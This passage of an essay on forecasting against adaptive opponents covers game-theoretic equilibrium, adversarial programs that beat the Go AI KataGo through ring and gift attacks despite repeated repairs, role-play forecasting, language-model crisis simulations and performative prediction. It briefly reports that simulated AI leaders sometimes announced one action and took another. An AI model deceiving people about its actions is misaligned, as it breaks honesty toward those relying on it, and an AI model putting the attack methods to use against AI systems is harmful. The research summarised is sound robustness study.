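He advises the other side to find more options. He imagines the Soviet Union choosing between New York and Los Angeles for a nuclear attack, while the United States has enough defensive missiles to protect one city with a 75% chance of stopping the attack. With two possible targets, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five, it succeeds 15% of the time. In the warehouse game, a third target worth 1 would raise the defender's average loss from 0.75 to about 0.86, and the most likely targets would each have only a 43% chance of being raided.

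### How predictable people are

The game provides a way to test whether people play like this. At equilibrium, raids on A and B bring in the same average amount, because if one brought in more, the attacker should choose it more often. Tennis players face a similar choice when they serve to the receiver's left or right, so at equilibrium a server should win the same share of points on both sides, even when serving to one side much more often.

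Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, tested this on nearly half a million serves from professional tennis matches. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so, and better players came closer to it than weaker ones. Professional footballers taking penalties also score about equally often whichever side they choose.

Equal win rates don't rule out patterns in the order of serves. Some researchers have found that tennis players switch sides more often than chance would produce, which a receiver could exploit. But frequent switching could be good play if a serve is easier to return when it goes to the same place as the last one. A server can also give away a random choice through body language. Pete Sampras prevented this by tossing the ball to the same place for every serve.

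Ordinary people in laboratories are easier to predict. In a 1987 experiment, pairs of players chose among four cards 105 times for small sums of money. The equilibrium was to play the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20%. Players' overall proportions were fairly close to this, but their earlier choices helped predict their next ones.

Models trained on data do well at predicting how people play a game for the first time. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 matrix games, in which a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices, as in the warehouse game. A neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The researchers then used the network to build a simpler, interpretable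 model that predicted almost as well. In that model, people reason less well about their opponents in more complicated games.

These results are encouraging for someone forecasting an inexperienced negotiator's opening move, but they are less informative about the tenth round against a professional. Zhu and colleagues studied initial play, and the players made their choices before the network existed, so none of them could gain by defying its predictions. By contrast, a tennis server faces an opponent who studies his habits and exploits them.

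### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They score by surrounding territory and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is much better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and it then searches through possible continuations. It therefore makes forecasts against an opponent who benefits from its mistakes.

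In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These opponents played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position. The first one learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

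Researchers trained a second opponent against the repaired version of KataGo. This opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games even when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

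During these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. When a 99% forecast is wrong, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. KataGo's forecasts were much more accurate in games against itself, where such rings are rare.

The opponent that beat KataGo was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, whereas KataGo beats professionals. The result was therefore hard to foresee from ordinary ratings. KataGo's long record of success against strong players didn't show how it would do against an opponent looking for a specific weakness.

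Restricting access to a program only partly protects it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against an unrelated KataGo bot. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since used the attack against several other Go programs, so someone who can't query a private system may be able to practise on a public one.

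But the first step took a lot of practice. Training the ring attacker used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker could lose as many games as it needed to while it learned. A litigant can't fight the same case thousands of times to find out what a judge overlooks. The Go results apply more directly to people who can test a forecasting program often and with little to lose, such as fraudsters submitting small claims to an insurer's screening software.

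### Why the repairs didn't last

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions that arise in the ring attack. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and its win rate recovered to 47% using a slightly different version of the same attack.

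*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind large language models, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

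| Program | Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | KataGo's or the new program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 91% with a new kind of attack | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% with a ring attack | 4,096 |
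| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on positions from both of those attacks too | 56% | 65,536 |
| Tseng and colleagues' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Tseng and colleagues' new program | Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates are not directly comparable because more search generally makes a program harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. The attacker that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time won only 4% when that version searched eight times as much. Another attacker, from the last of the nine rounds, won 42% against that version at 65,536 steps.

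The 91% came from the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and the rules then forbid it to take a stone back. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People who know about the ring can easily handle all these variations, but a network that had learned to resist one often failed against the next.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack that doesn't change takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An outsider could still muster that much, because the attacker that reached 81% used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. The same problem can arise when a company retrains a fraud detector after a wave of false claims. High accuracy on last year's tricks shows that the company has dealt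 with them, but it is little help in predicting what the same fraudsters will try next.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The networks in those tests are now out of date. KataGo's developers released their first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026 and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Practice games for the main training run began switching to transformers in late August. Tseng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the new design alone will remove the weakness. However, their transformer was trained much less than KataGo's networks, so its 78% loss rate isn't an estimate for the current program.

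Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, beat KataGo in a match shortly before the switch, apparently without the ring attack. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reports that he lost the first game in July 2026 but won the next two. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, while he had five hours plus extra time.

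After losing the first game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. A forecast based on the first game could have gone wrong because Shin had a reason to change his approach and two days to do it. The match is weak evidence of who would win on equal terms, and three games are too few for a reliable win rate.

Researchers have also tried training methods that should leave fewer weaknesses. They measure what remains as exploitability, which is how much more an ideal opponent could win than at equilibrium. In the warehouse game, always guarding B has an exploitability of 2.25, because an attacker who knows about it takes 3 a night instead of 0.75. The figure for always guarding A is 0.25. In large games nobody can calculate the ideal opponent, so researchers train an opponent and see how well it does.

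*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this test to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly learned by a method that had worked well in the board game Stratego and that Tseng and colleagues had suggested as a possible remedy for Go. Opponents trained specifically to beat an early version of Solly won about 1 unit per round. They still won against much more experienced versions, but only about 0.25 units per round, so practice had removed most of the weakness that these opponents could find.

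*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods of training programs to play a two-player game. In some of them, a program practises against a population of rivals instead of only itself. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But for every method, opponents trained against the finished program eventually won more than half their games. Both sets of results are minimum estimates of exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might have won more.

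## Finding moves that are not in the data

Unlike KataGo's attackers, someone forecasting a strike or a lawsuit gets only one try, and a move nobody has made before may decide the outcome.

### Why good calibration doesn't help

Suppose a model gives the bidder a 70% chance of success in each of 100 hostile takeovers, and 70 of the bids succeed. The model is perfectly calibrated. But in ten of the takeovers, the target company came up with a new defence and the bid failed. Of the other 90 bids, 70 succeeded, or 78%. The 70% forecast was therefore too high for the first group and too low for the second, and bidders could not tell from it which bids would meet a new defence.

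In 1982, the lawyer Martin Lipton devised the "poison pill", which lets a takeover target's other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a raider's stake passes a set size. A model trained on bids up to 1981 could not have included it. Once other companies copied the pill, the success rates of earlier bids no longer applied.

A move that is missing from the data can still be easy to find if the rules list it. The import surcharge of February 2026 is an example, since the Trade Act already described the power used to impose it. Most conflicts have no such list, so the forecaster has to ask experts, analyse the situation as a game, imagine being in the other side's position, or get people to act out the conflict.

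### Acting out the conflict

In 1999 New Zealand split up its state-owned electricity generator. A competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives played the roles of those companies' managers in simulated trading. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

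In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tells this story and then tests the method on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steelmaker's quarrel over whether to build new plants. Everyone received the same descriptions of the conflict and its roles, along with a list of possible decisions. Some students picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, whom Green recruited by email, did the same using any methods they liked. Other students each took one role and improvised with the other characters for up to about an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

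Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three new conflicts and dropped an old one, for a total of eight. He and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong then tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. In *Role Thinking*, which covered nine conflicts, they asked students and naval officers in postgraduate study to think through how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision.

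| Method | Six conflicts | Eight conflicts | Nine conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from the list at random | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| Students' unaided judgement | 28% | 31% | |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% | |
| Students thinking about the roles | | | 33% |
| Naval postgraduates thinking about the roles | | | 31% |
| Groups acting out the roles | 64% | 62% | 60% |

People with relevant expertise did no better than novices when they relied on their own judgement. Green's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. Experts who used no formal method got about a third of their forecasts right.

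The failure of role thinking suggests why acting works. The people who thought about the roles had the same information as the actors, but they had to imagine every offer, refusal and counter-offer themselves. In a group, each actor responds to counter-offers from other people, which may differ from what the actor expected.

Role-playing also did well where the real decision was surprising. In three of the eight conflicts, novices did worse than chance, which means most of them thought the real decision unlikely. In these conflicts, the Dutch government gave in to artists demanding financial support, supermarkets made a long-term commitment to selling a manufacturer's appliances, and American football players went on strike for most of the season. Novices averaged 11% accuracy on these three, game theorists 19% and role-players 55%.

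A single role-play is still wrong nearly two times in five. Running about ten and taking the most common result gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. Green estimated that a role-play with six students costs about as much as an hour of an expert's time. Writing the description takes much longer, perhaps a week.

### What the experiments leave open

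Eight conflicts is a small sample, even with hundreds of forecasts, because all the forecasts about one conflict are judged against the same outcome. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. But that calculation depends on the eight being a fair sample of conflicts, and Green and Armstrong chose them partly because information about them was easy to get.

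The conflict that Green dropped concerned a drug company's conduct towards its customers. Game theorists got it right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Like Armstrong before him, Green left it out because only the company's board took part, so the two sides never interacted. That is a reasonable justification, but both men already knew the result, and the exclusion lowered the game theorists' average on the original conflicts from 37% to 28%.

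The game theorists also had less reason to work hard than a paid consultant would. In the first experiment, 21 of the 558 people Green wrote to sent in forecasts, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Green concedes there is no evidence they built formal models, so his results show how well game theorists forecast more than how well game theory works as a forecasting method.

The list of options is the biggest problem for someone looking for unexpected moves. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled it after the conflict was over, so they could make sure the real decision was on it. A forecaster in a live dispute has to write the list without knowing the outcome, and may leave out the option that is eventually chosen. The role-players in the first experiment also saw the list before they started, which may have steered them. Five people later compared the lists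 with what had happened, and mostly felt that no option fully matched in three of the conflicts.

Green's three new conflicts were a replication of sorts, and the role-players got 63% of those forecasts right. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. The finding that experts forecast poorly has wider support. *Experts who don't know they don't know*, a comment on Green and Armstrong's work, calls this unsurprising and cites Philip Tetlock's study of thousands of forecasts by hundreds of political experts. Tetlock's study doesn't show whether role-playing students would have done better.

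### Language models in the roles

Language models can play all the parts in a role-play in minutes, so a forecaster could run a thousand instead of ten. In an early attempt, *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) trained nine copies of the small model GPT-2, each on the opinions of a different Supreme Court justice, and had them vote. They got 60% of 96 cases right, while a single model trained on majority opinions got 54%. Always predicting that the Court will reverse the lower court usually does better than either. The copies tended to be less accurate for justices who were more willing to overturn precedent. One would expect this of a method that learns from the record, but with only nine justices it could easily be luck.

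Today's models are far more capable, but few researchers have compared simulations by these models with what real people did. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models played governments and organisations in four crisis exercises, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland. Students on American university courses had played the same exercises. For each economic, security or political decision, the players chose from a menu of three to six actions.

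In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, after the players had learned the results of the first, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Choosing at random from the available actions would give between 17% and 33%. So the models could predict the students' opening moves to some extent, but could barely predict how they would respond to events. However, each group of students played a different actor, so nobody knows how often two groups in the same position would have agreed. The students were also not real governments. When the models explained their choices, they wrote mostly about stability and cooperation and little about how to outwit an adversary.

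Other simulations have produced more aggressive play. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Solopova and colleagues note that these models sometimes announced one action and took another. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which models were markedly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and changed their behaviour a lot when the researchers described the scenario differently. If rewording the briefing can make a cautious simulated government reckless, a thousand runs from the same briefing are much less informative than they look.

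A thousand runs may also produce nearly the same story each time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models resemble people on average but become more deterministic as they grow more capable. A forecaster looking for rare moves needs varied runs, and a model can match people's average behavior without producing them.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a game where obvious play tends to lose. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The obvious plan is to split the trips evenly, with about 11 to each state. The entry that won the first two tournaments gave two states 21 trips each, one state 17 and two states 13 each, which left 15 for the other four combined. It beats the even split by five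 states to four.

More than 200 people entered, and the language models' entries were simpler and more stereotyped than theirs. People took all top ten places when the models first joined, but this is weak evidence because only a few models took part. People still did better when the researchers included as many model entries as human ones. The people submitted their entries by early November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

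*Digital Pantheon* (2026) makes the most direct comparison with a real negotiation. Models playing political parties negotiated a coalition agreement, and the researchers checked every measure in it against the agreement that the Flemish government had adopted in 2019. Some of the simulated measures could be traced to something a party had asked for, but most of the measures with no traceable source did not appear in the real agreement. The real agreement had been public for years, so the models could have seen it in training, which would make the simulation look more accurate than it was.

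Simulated courts have helped with the more routine task of predicting sentences. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), models played five courtroom roles, and a system predicted the real prison terms and fines better when given the simulated trial. Legal experts often preferred the models' arguments to those of the real judges and lawyers. Sentences vary within a familiar range, though, so a system can predict them well without foreseeing an unusual defence. Other projects don't measure foresight. A language model graded the judgments in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), and the trade negotiation simulator *TradeWar* (2026) is described as "non-predictive" in scope.

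So far the models have mostly repeated typical moves, although in some tests the menus included no others. A better test would have a model list the possible moves in disputes that are still open, then count how often the list included the decisive move once the disputes end. The scoring would have to penalize long lists, since a list of 500 moves will contain nearly everything. Until someone runs that test, it makes more sense to use a language model to suggest moves for a person to check than to take probabilities from its simulations.

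### Forecasting what would follow from a move

Once a forecaster has thought of a move, the next step is to estimate the likely outcome if the actor makes it. For example, a lawyer might estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning under each of three moves available to the defendant. Such conditional forecasts are hard to score because, if the defendant chooses one move, the forecasts for the other two will never have a result. Prediction markets handle this by refunding bets when the condition isn't met.

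If each condition comes true 10% of the time, a tester needs 1,000 conditional forecasts to get 100 results. Those 100 are also subject to a selection effect. Defendants who make a generous offer before trial often do so because they have seen damaging evidence in their own files. A forecaster who predicts that plaintiffs will usually win at trial after refusing such an offer may score well, but a defendant with clean files would be wrong to conclude that making an offer will hurt his chances.

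Scott Alexander (2026) makes the same distinction with an election in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win. But a person deciding how to vote wants to know what a Democratic victory would cause.

Alexander's post is also the best available account of how well AI systems do at this, though it relies on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the question. The researchers expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the best people at conditional forecasts,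 and they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. Several companies already sell AI conditional forecasting.

One remedy is to ask about more conditions at once. If a model forecasts the economy for every combination of ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the country is at war, it can compare pairs of forecasts that differ only in who won the election. That takes 1,024 forecasts, which is far too many to ask of a person but easy for an AI system to produce. The remedy works only if the ten circumstances include every one that matters, and they probably wouldn't in the case of the defendant's secret files.

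The institute is also testing AI systems on Freeciv, a free computer game about building empires. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can check every conditional forecast. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts might be similar in the real world. That is plausible for questions about how a system works, but less so for questions about what a frightened company director will do.

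### A tree with room for surprises

A forecaster can combine moves and conditional forecasts in a tree. Suppose a union wants a 5% pay rise for the workers at a warehouse, and she wants to estimate the chance that they will have it by 1 March. She lists three things the company might do, gives each a probability, and estimates the chance of the pay rise in each case. She also reserves 10% for anything she hasn't thought of.

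| The company's main move | Probability | Chance of the pay rise if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiates | 55% | 70% | 38.5% |
| Sits out a strike using agency workers | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Moves the work to another site | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Something not on the list | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 49% |

If she had considered only the most likely move, she would have said 70%. She can also use the tree to check her numbers, whichever move the company makes. Her direct estimate for the pay rise should match the one she gets from the tree, so if she says 65% when asked directly, one of her numbers must be wrong.

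The forecaster can estimate the 10% for surprises from past cases. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a rule for doing this during their wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the forecaster has records of 40 similar disputes, and four of the employers each did something that no other employer did, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%. The rule assumes that the next employer is like the earlier ones. But an employer who knows that the union has studied those disputes has a reason to try something new, so 10% is closer to a minimum.

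She can't know how a move she hasn't thought of would turn out, but she can work out how much it could change her forecast. If a pay rise were impossible after such a move, the total would be 47%, and if it were certain, 57%. She set that chance low, at 20%, because the company would choose the move and would presumably choose one that helped it.

The tree is easy to update. Suppose the agency refuses to supply workers during a strike, which removes the second branch. Scaling up the other three in proportion, so that they add to 100%, raises the chance of the pay rise to 55%. But if the company badly wants to avoid paying, losing that option will make it look harder for a new one, so the share for surprises should grow by more than the others. Putting that share at 20% brings the forecast down to 53%.

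## Correcting for the effect of the forecast itself

If a forecaster publishes a 53% chance that the workers will get a pay rise, the company may realize its position is weak and look harder for a way out, or the union may relax. Either reaction could make 53% wrong, even if it was a good estimate when she made it. She could allow for the reaction in advance, but then she would publish a different number, which would cause a different reaction.

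### Morgenstern's doubt and the replies of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem had no solution. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, he argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", as Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*. He compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes trying to guess what Professor Moriarty will do while Moriarty tries to guess what Holmes expects. Each guess gives the other man a reason to change his plan, and an economy contains far more than two people. Morgenstern believed forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, he also saw that the effect depends on a forecaster's authority and reach.

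In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which considered forecasts of prices. They distinguished private forecasts, which can't affect the outcome because nobody else knows about them, from public ones, which can. Herbert Simon's reply, published the same year, considered forecasts of elections, where voters may move towards the party that is ahead in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or the one that is behind (the underdog effect). Researchers still disagree about how strong these effects are (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*).

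All three economists concluded that at least one public forecast will still be correct after people react to it, as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. This can be shown on a square graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It can't start below the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square, and it can't end above the diagonal, because the diagonal ends at the top. Since the reaction is continuous, the line has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is called a fixed point.

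### Three reactions

Suppose a town council will soon vote on closing a library, and the local newspaper publishes the probability that it will close. If the paper makes closure look unlikely, the library's supporters stay at home and the council will probably go ahead. If closure looks likely, they fill the public gallery and some councillors lose their nerve. Let p be the published probability of closure and f(p) the resulting one:

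f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

The chance of closure is 90% if the paper publishes a forecast of zero and 30% if it publishes a forecast of 100%. If the chance falls linearly between those points, the fixed point is where p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. When the paper publishes 56.25%, enough supporters turn up to bring the actual chance of closure to 56.25%.

An editor who doesn't know what a fixed point is could still find it by trial and error. Suppose she first publishes 90%. The supporters mobilize, her reporters ask the councillors how they will vote, and she now estimates the chance of closure at 36%. She publishes 36%, the supporters relax, and the chance rises to 68%. Each update moves her forecast to the other side of the fixed point but only 60% as far away, so after seven updates it is within one percentage point.

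In another town the reaction might be twice as strong, with f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, held between 0 and 1. There is still a fixed point, at 50%, but each update increases her forecast's distance from it by 20%. If she starts at 55%, she then publishes 44%, 57%, 41% and 60%, and eventually alternates between 0 and 100%.

In a third town, the crowd makes no difference, but a rich former resident has decided to buy the building for the town if the published chance of closure reaches 50%. Then f(p) is 0.9 when p is below 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.5 or higher, so a forecast of 49% makes closure 90% likely and a forecast of 50% makes it 10% likely. No forecast matches the chance of closure it produces, because the line on the graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it and never touches it.

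| Forecast | f = 0.9 − 0.6p | f = 1.1 − 1.2p | f = 0.9, or 0.1 from p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 36% | 2% | 10% |
| Third | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Fourth | 49% | 0% | 10% |
| Fifth | 61% | 100% | 90% |
| Fixed point | 56.25% | 50% | None |

The editor in the second town can easily fix her problem by moving only halfway towards each new estimate. She goes from 90% to 46%, then to 50.4%, and soon gets very close to 50%. Halfway steps don't help in the third town, where there is no stable forecast to approach. However, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who randomizes can be right on average even when the reaction jumps.

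The jump in the third town also depends on the editor knowing the buyer's threshold exactly. Suppose she knows only that it lies between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely. From her point of view, the chance of closure then falls steadily from 90% to 10% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%, and it is 50% when the forecast is 50%. Over many such towns, a 50% forecast would be calibrated. In each town, though, the buyer's threshold is already fixed, so the real chance is either 90% or 10%.

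### What the forecaster has to know

Proving that a correct forecast exists is easier than finding one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's argument has to know the whole reaction, including how much people will believe the forecast. If only half of the library's supporters trust the newspaper, the reaction might be f(p) = 0.9 − 0.3p. The correct forecast is then 69%, but an editor who assumes full trust would publish 56%, and the actual chance of closure would be 73%. The newspaper's influence would also shrink if a rival started publishing its own forecasts.

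Palacio-Vera's own model replaces this knowledge with learning. Its two kinds of people both revise their expectations when these turn out to be wrong. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they think it will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a bank run. If a large share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it.

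If all the depositors are trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a forecast of a run causes a run and a forecast of calm keeps the bank open, so either forecast would come true. The line on the graph therefore meets the diagonal at least twice, and even someone who knew everything about the bank's finances could not tell from them which forecast is the right one to publish.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled an economy in which people trade under uncertainty and showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, so the 1954 result doesn't automatically apply to forecasters who use everything they know.

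### When a trained model makes the forecasts

The newspaper publishes one number that everybody reads, whereas a learned predictor makes a separate forecast for each loan applicant, pupil or lawsuit. Its designers usually respond to changes in behaviour by retraining it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the mathematics to this situation in *Performative Prediction*, their term for prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

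They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Using the model leads to a particular mix of cases and outcomes, which they call D(θ). A bank that uses a strict model, for instance, will end up with different applicants and different defaults from a bank that uses a lenient one. They judge the model by its performative risk, its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

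PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is one case, including its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, which measures error, such as the squared gap in the Brier score. In ordinary machine learning the cases come from a fixed source, so the designer only has to find the θ that fits them best. Here θ appears twice because changing the model also changes the cases.

A model whose forecasts affect outcomes can be good in two ways. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produced leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same algebra applies to a bank.

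Suppose the bank forecasts whether customers who have missed a payment will default. On ordinary terms, 70% of those with other debts would default, and 30% of those without. The bank offers ordinary terms when the forecast is 50%. For every ten points above that, it toughens the terms enough to raise the default rate by two points, and for every ten points below, it eases them enough to lower the rate by two points.

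| Forecast for customers with other debts | Their default rate | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, ignoring the effect of the terms | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, the stable forecast | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, the optimal forecast | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecasts for customers without other debts are the mirror image, so the errors are the same. A bank that starts at 70% and retrains will move to 74%, then to almost 75%, and stay there because its forecasts now match its data. But it would get a better score by forecasting 83%, which is about seven points too high. The exaggerated forecast leads to tougher terms, so more people with other debts default and their behaviour becomes slightly easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank at the stable point would not discover this option from its own records, which contain only defaults under its current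 terms.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out the general pattern for yes-or-no events whose probability changes linearly with the forecast. The best-scoring forecast is too extreme when people go along with it and too close to 50% when they push against it. Their formula implies that the first newspaper would get its best expected score by publishing 54.5%, which would make closure 57.3% likely. This would improve its expected Brier score by less than 0.001 over the honest forecast of 56.25%. But if people go along with the forecast enough to move the event's probability by at least half as much as the forecast moves, the best-scoring forecast is usually 0 or 100%.

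The need for this correction also depends on whether people have had time to react to the forecast. Tsoy and colleagues contrast the results of a drug trial, which patients and doctors have time to absorb before the next trial, with a traffic forecast that changes every few minutes. Drivers may not have reacted to the latest forecast by the time anyone checks it. If they haven't, the best forecast for the next few minutes is the current state of the road, and only forecasts for later times need the correction.

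### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The first symbol, ε, measures how strongly the cases change when the model changes. If two models differ by a small amount, the cases they produce can differ by at most ε times that amount. The "earth mover's distance" measures the difference between the two sets of cases as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if it were a pile of soil.

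The other two symbols describe the loss. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values, and a high γ keeps retraining from overshooting. β limits how much a change in the cases or parameters can alter the loss's slope, which determines the direction in which training moves the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1.

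For the newspaper, the parameter is the published number and the loss is the squared gap, for which γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Updating converges in the first town, where ε is 0.6, but fails in the second, where it is 1.2. The third town has no finite ε, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can move the result by 80 points. Perdomo and colleagues use nearly the same example, except that the outcome on each side of the threshold is certain, to show that a stable model may not exist.

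The condition guarantees that retraining will settle even in the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if any one of their assumptions fails, they can construct a problem in which retraining never settles. But retraining may still settle in a particular problem that doesn't meet the condition. In their simulations of a bank, they also tried a method that takes less computation, adjusting the model by one small step each time instead of retraining it fully. None of their settings met the condition for that method, yet it still converged when reactions were weak.

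They also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly to the forecasts and the loss function curves sharply enough. A company whose forecasts barely affect anyone can therefore retrain as usual without losing much.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare two retraining schedules. The "greedy" approach releases a new version of the model after every new case, while the "lazy" approach collects many cases before each release. Both converge under the same condition, and the greedy approach works well when people react weakly to the forecasts. When reactions are stronger, the lazy approach converges faster and needs fewer releases, but it uses more data.

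### Changing one's features to pass a test

The job applicant who copies phrases from an advertisement into her CV is an example of strategic classification, in which people change the features that a model examines in order to get a better result. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. A person with features x chooses new features x′ to maximize

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

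where u is how much she benefits from the model's verdict on the new features and c is what it costs her to change. If one knows u, c and everyone's original features, one can work out D(θ). In the simplest version, only the features change, not the outcome that the model predicts.

Suppose a bank has one applicant at each whole-number credit score from 0 to 100, and only those who start at 60 or above will repay. Each applicant is willing to raise her score by up to ten points, for example by shuffling money between accounts. The bank at first lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Applicants who start between 50 and 59 raise their scores to exactly 60, and the bank makes ten bad loans.

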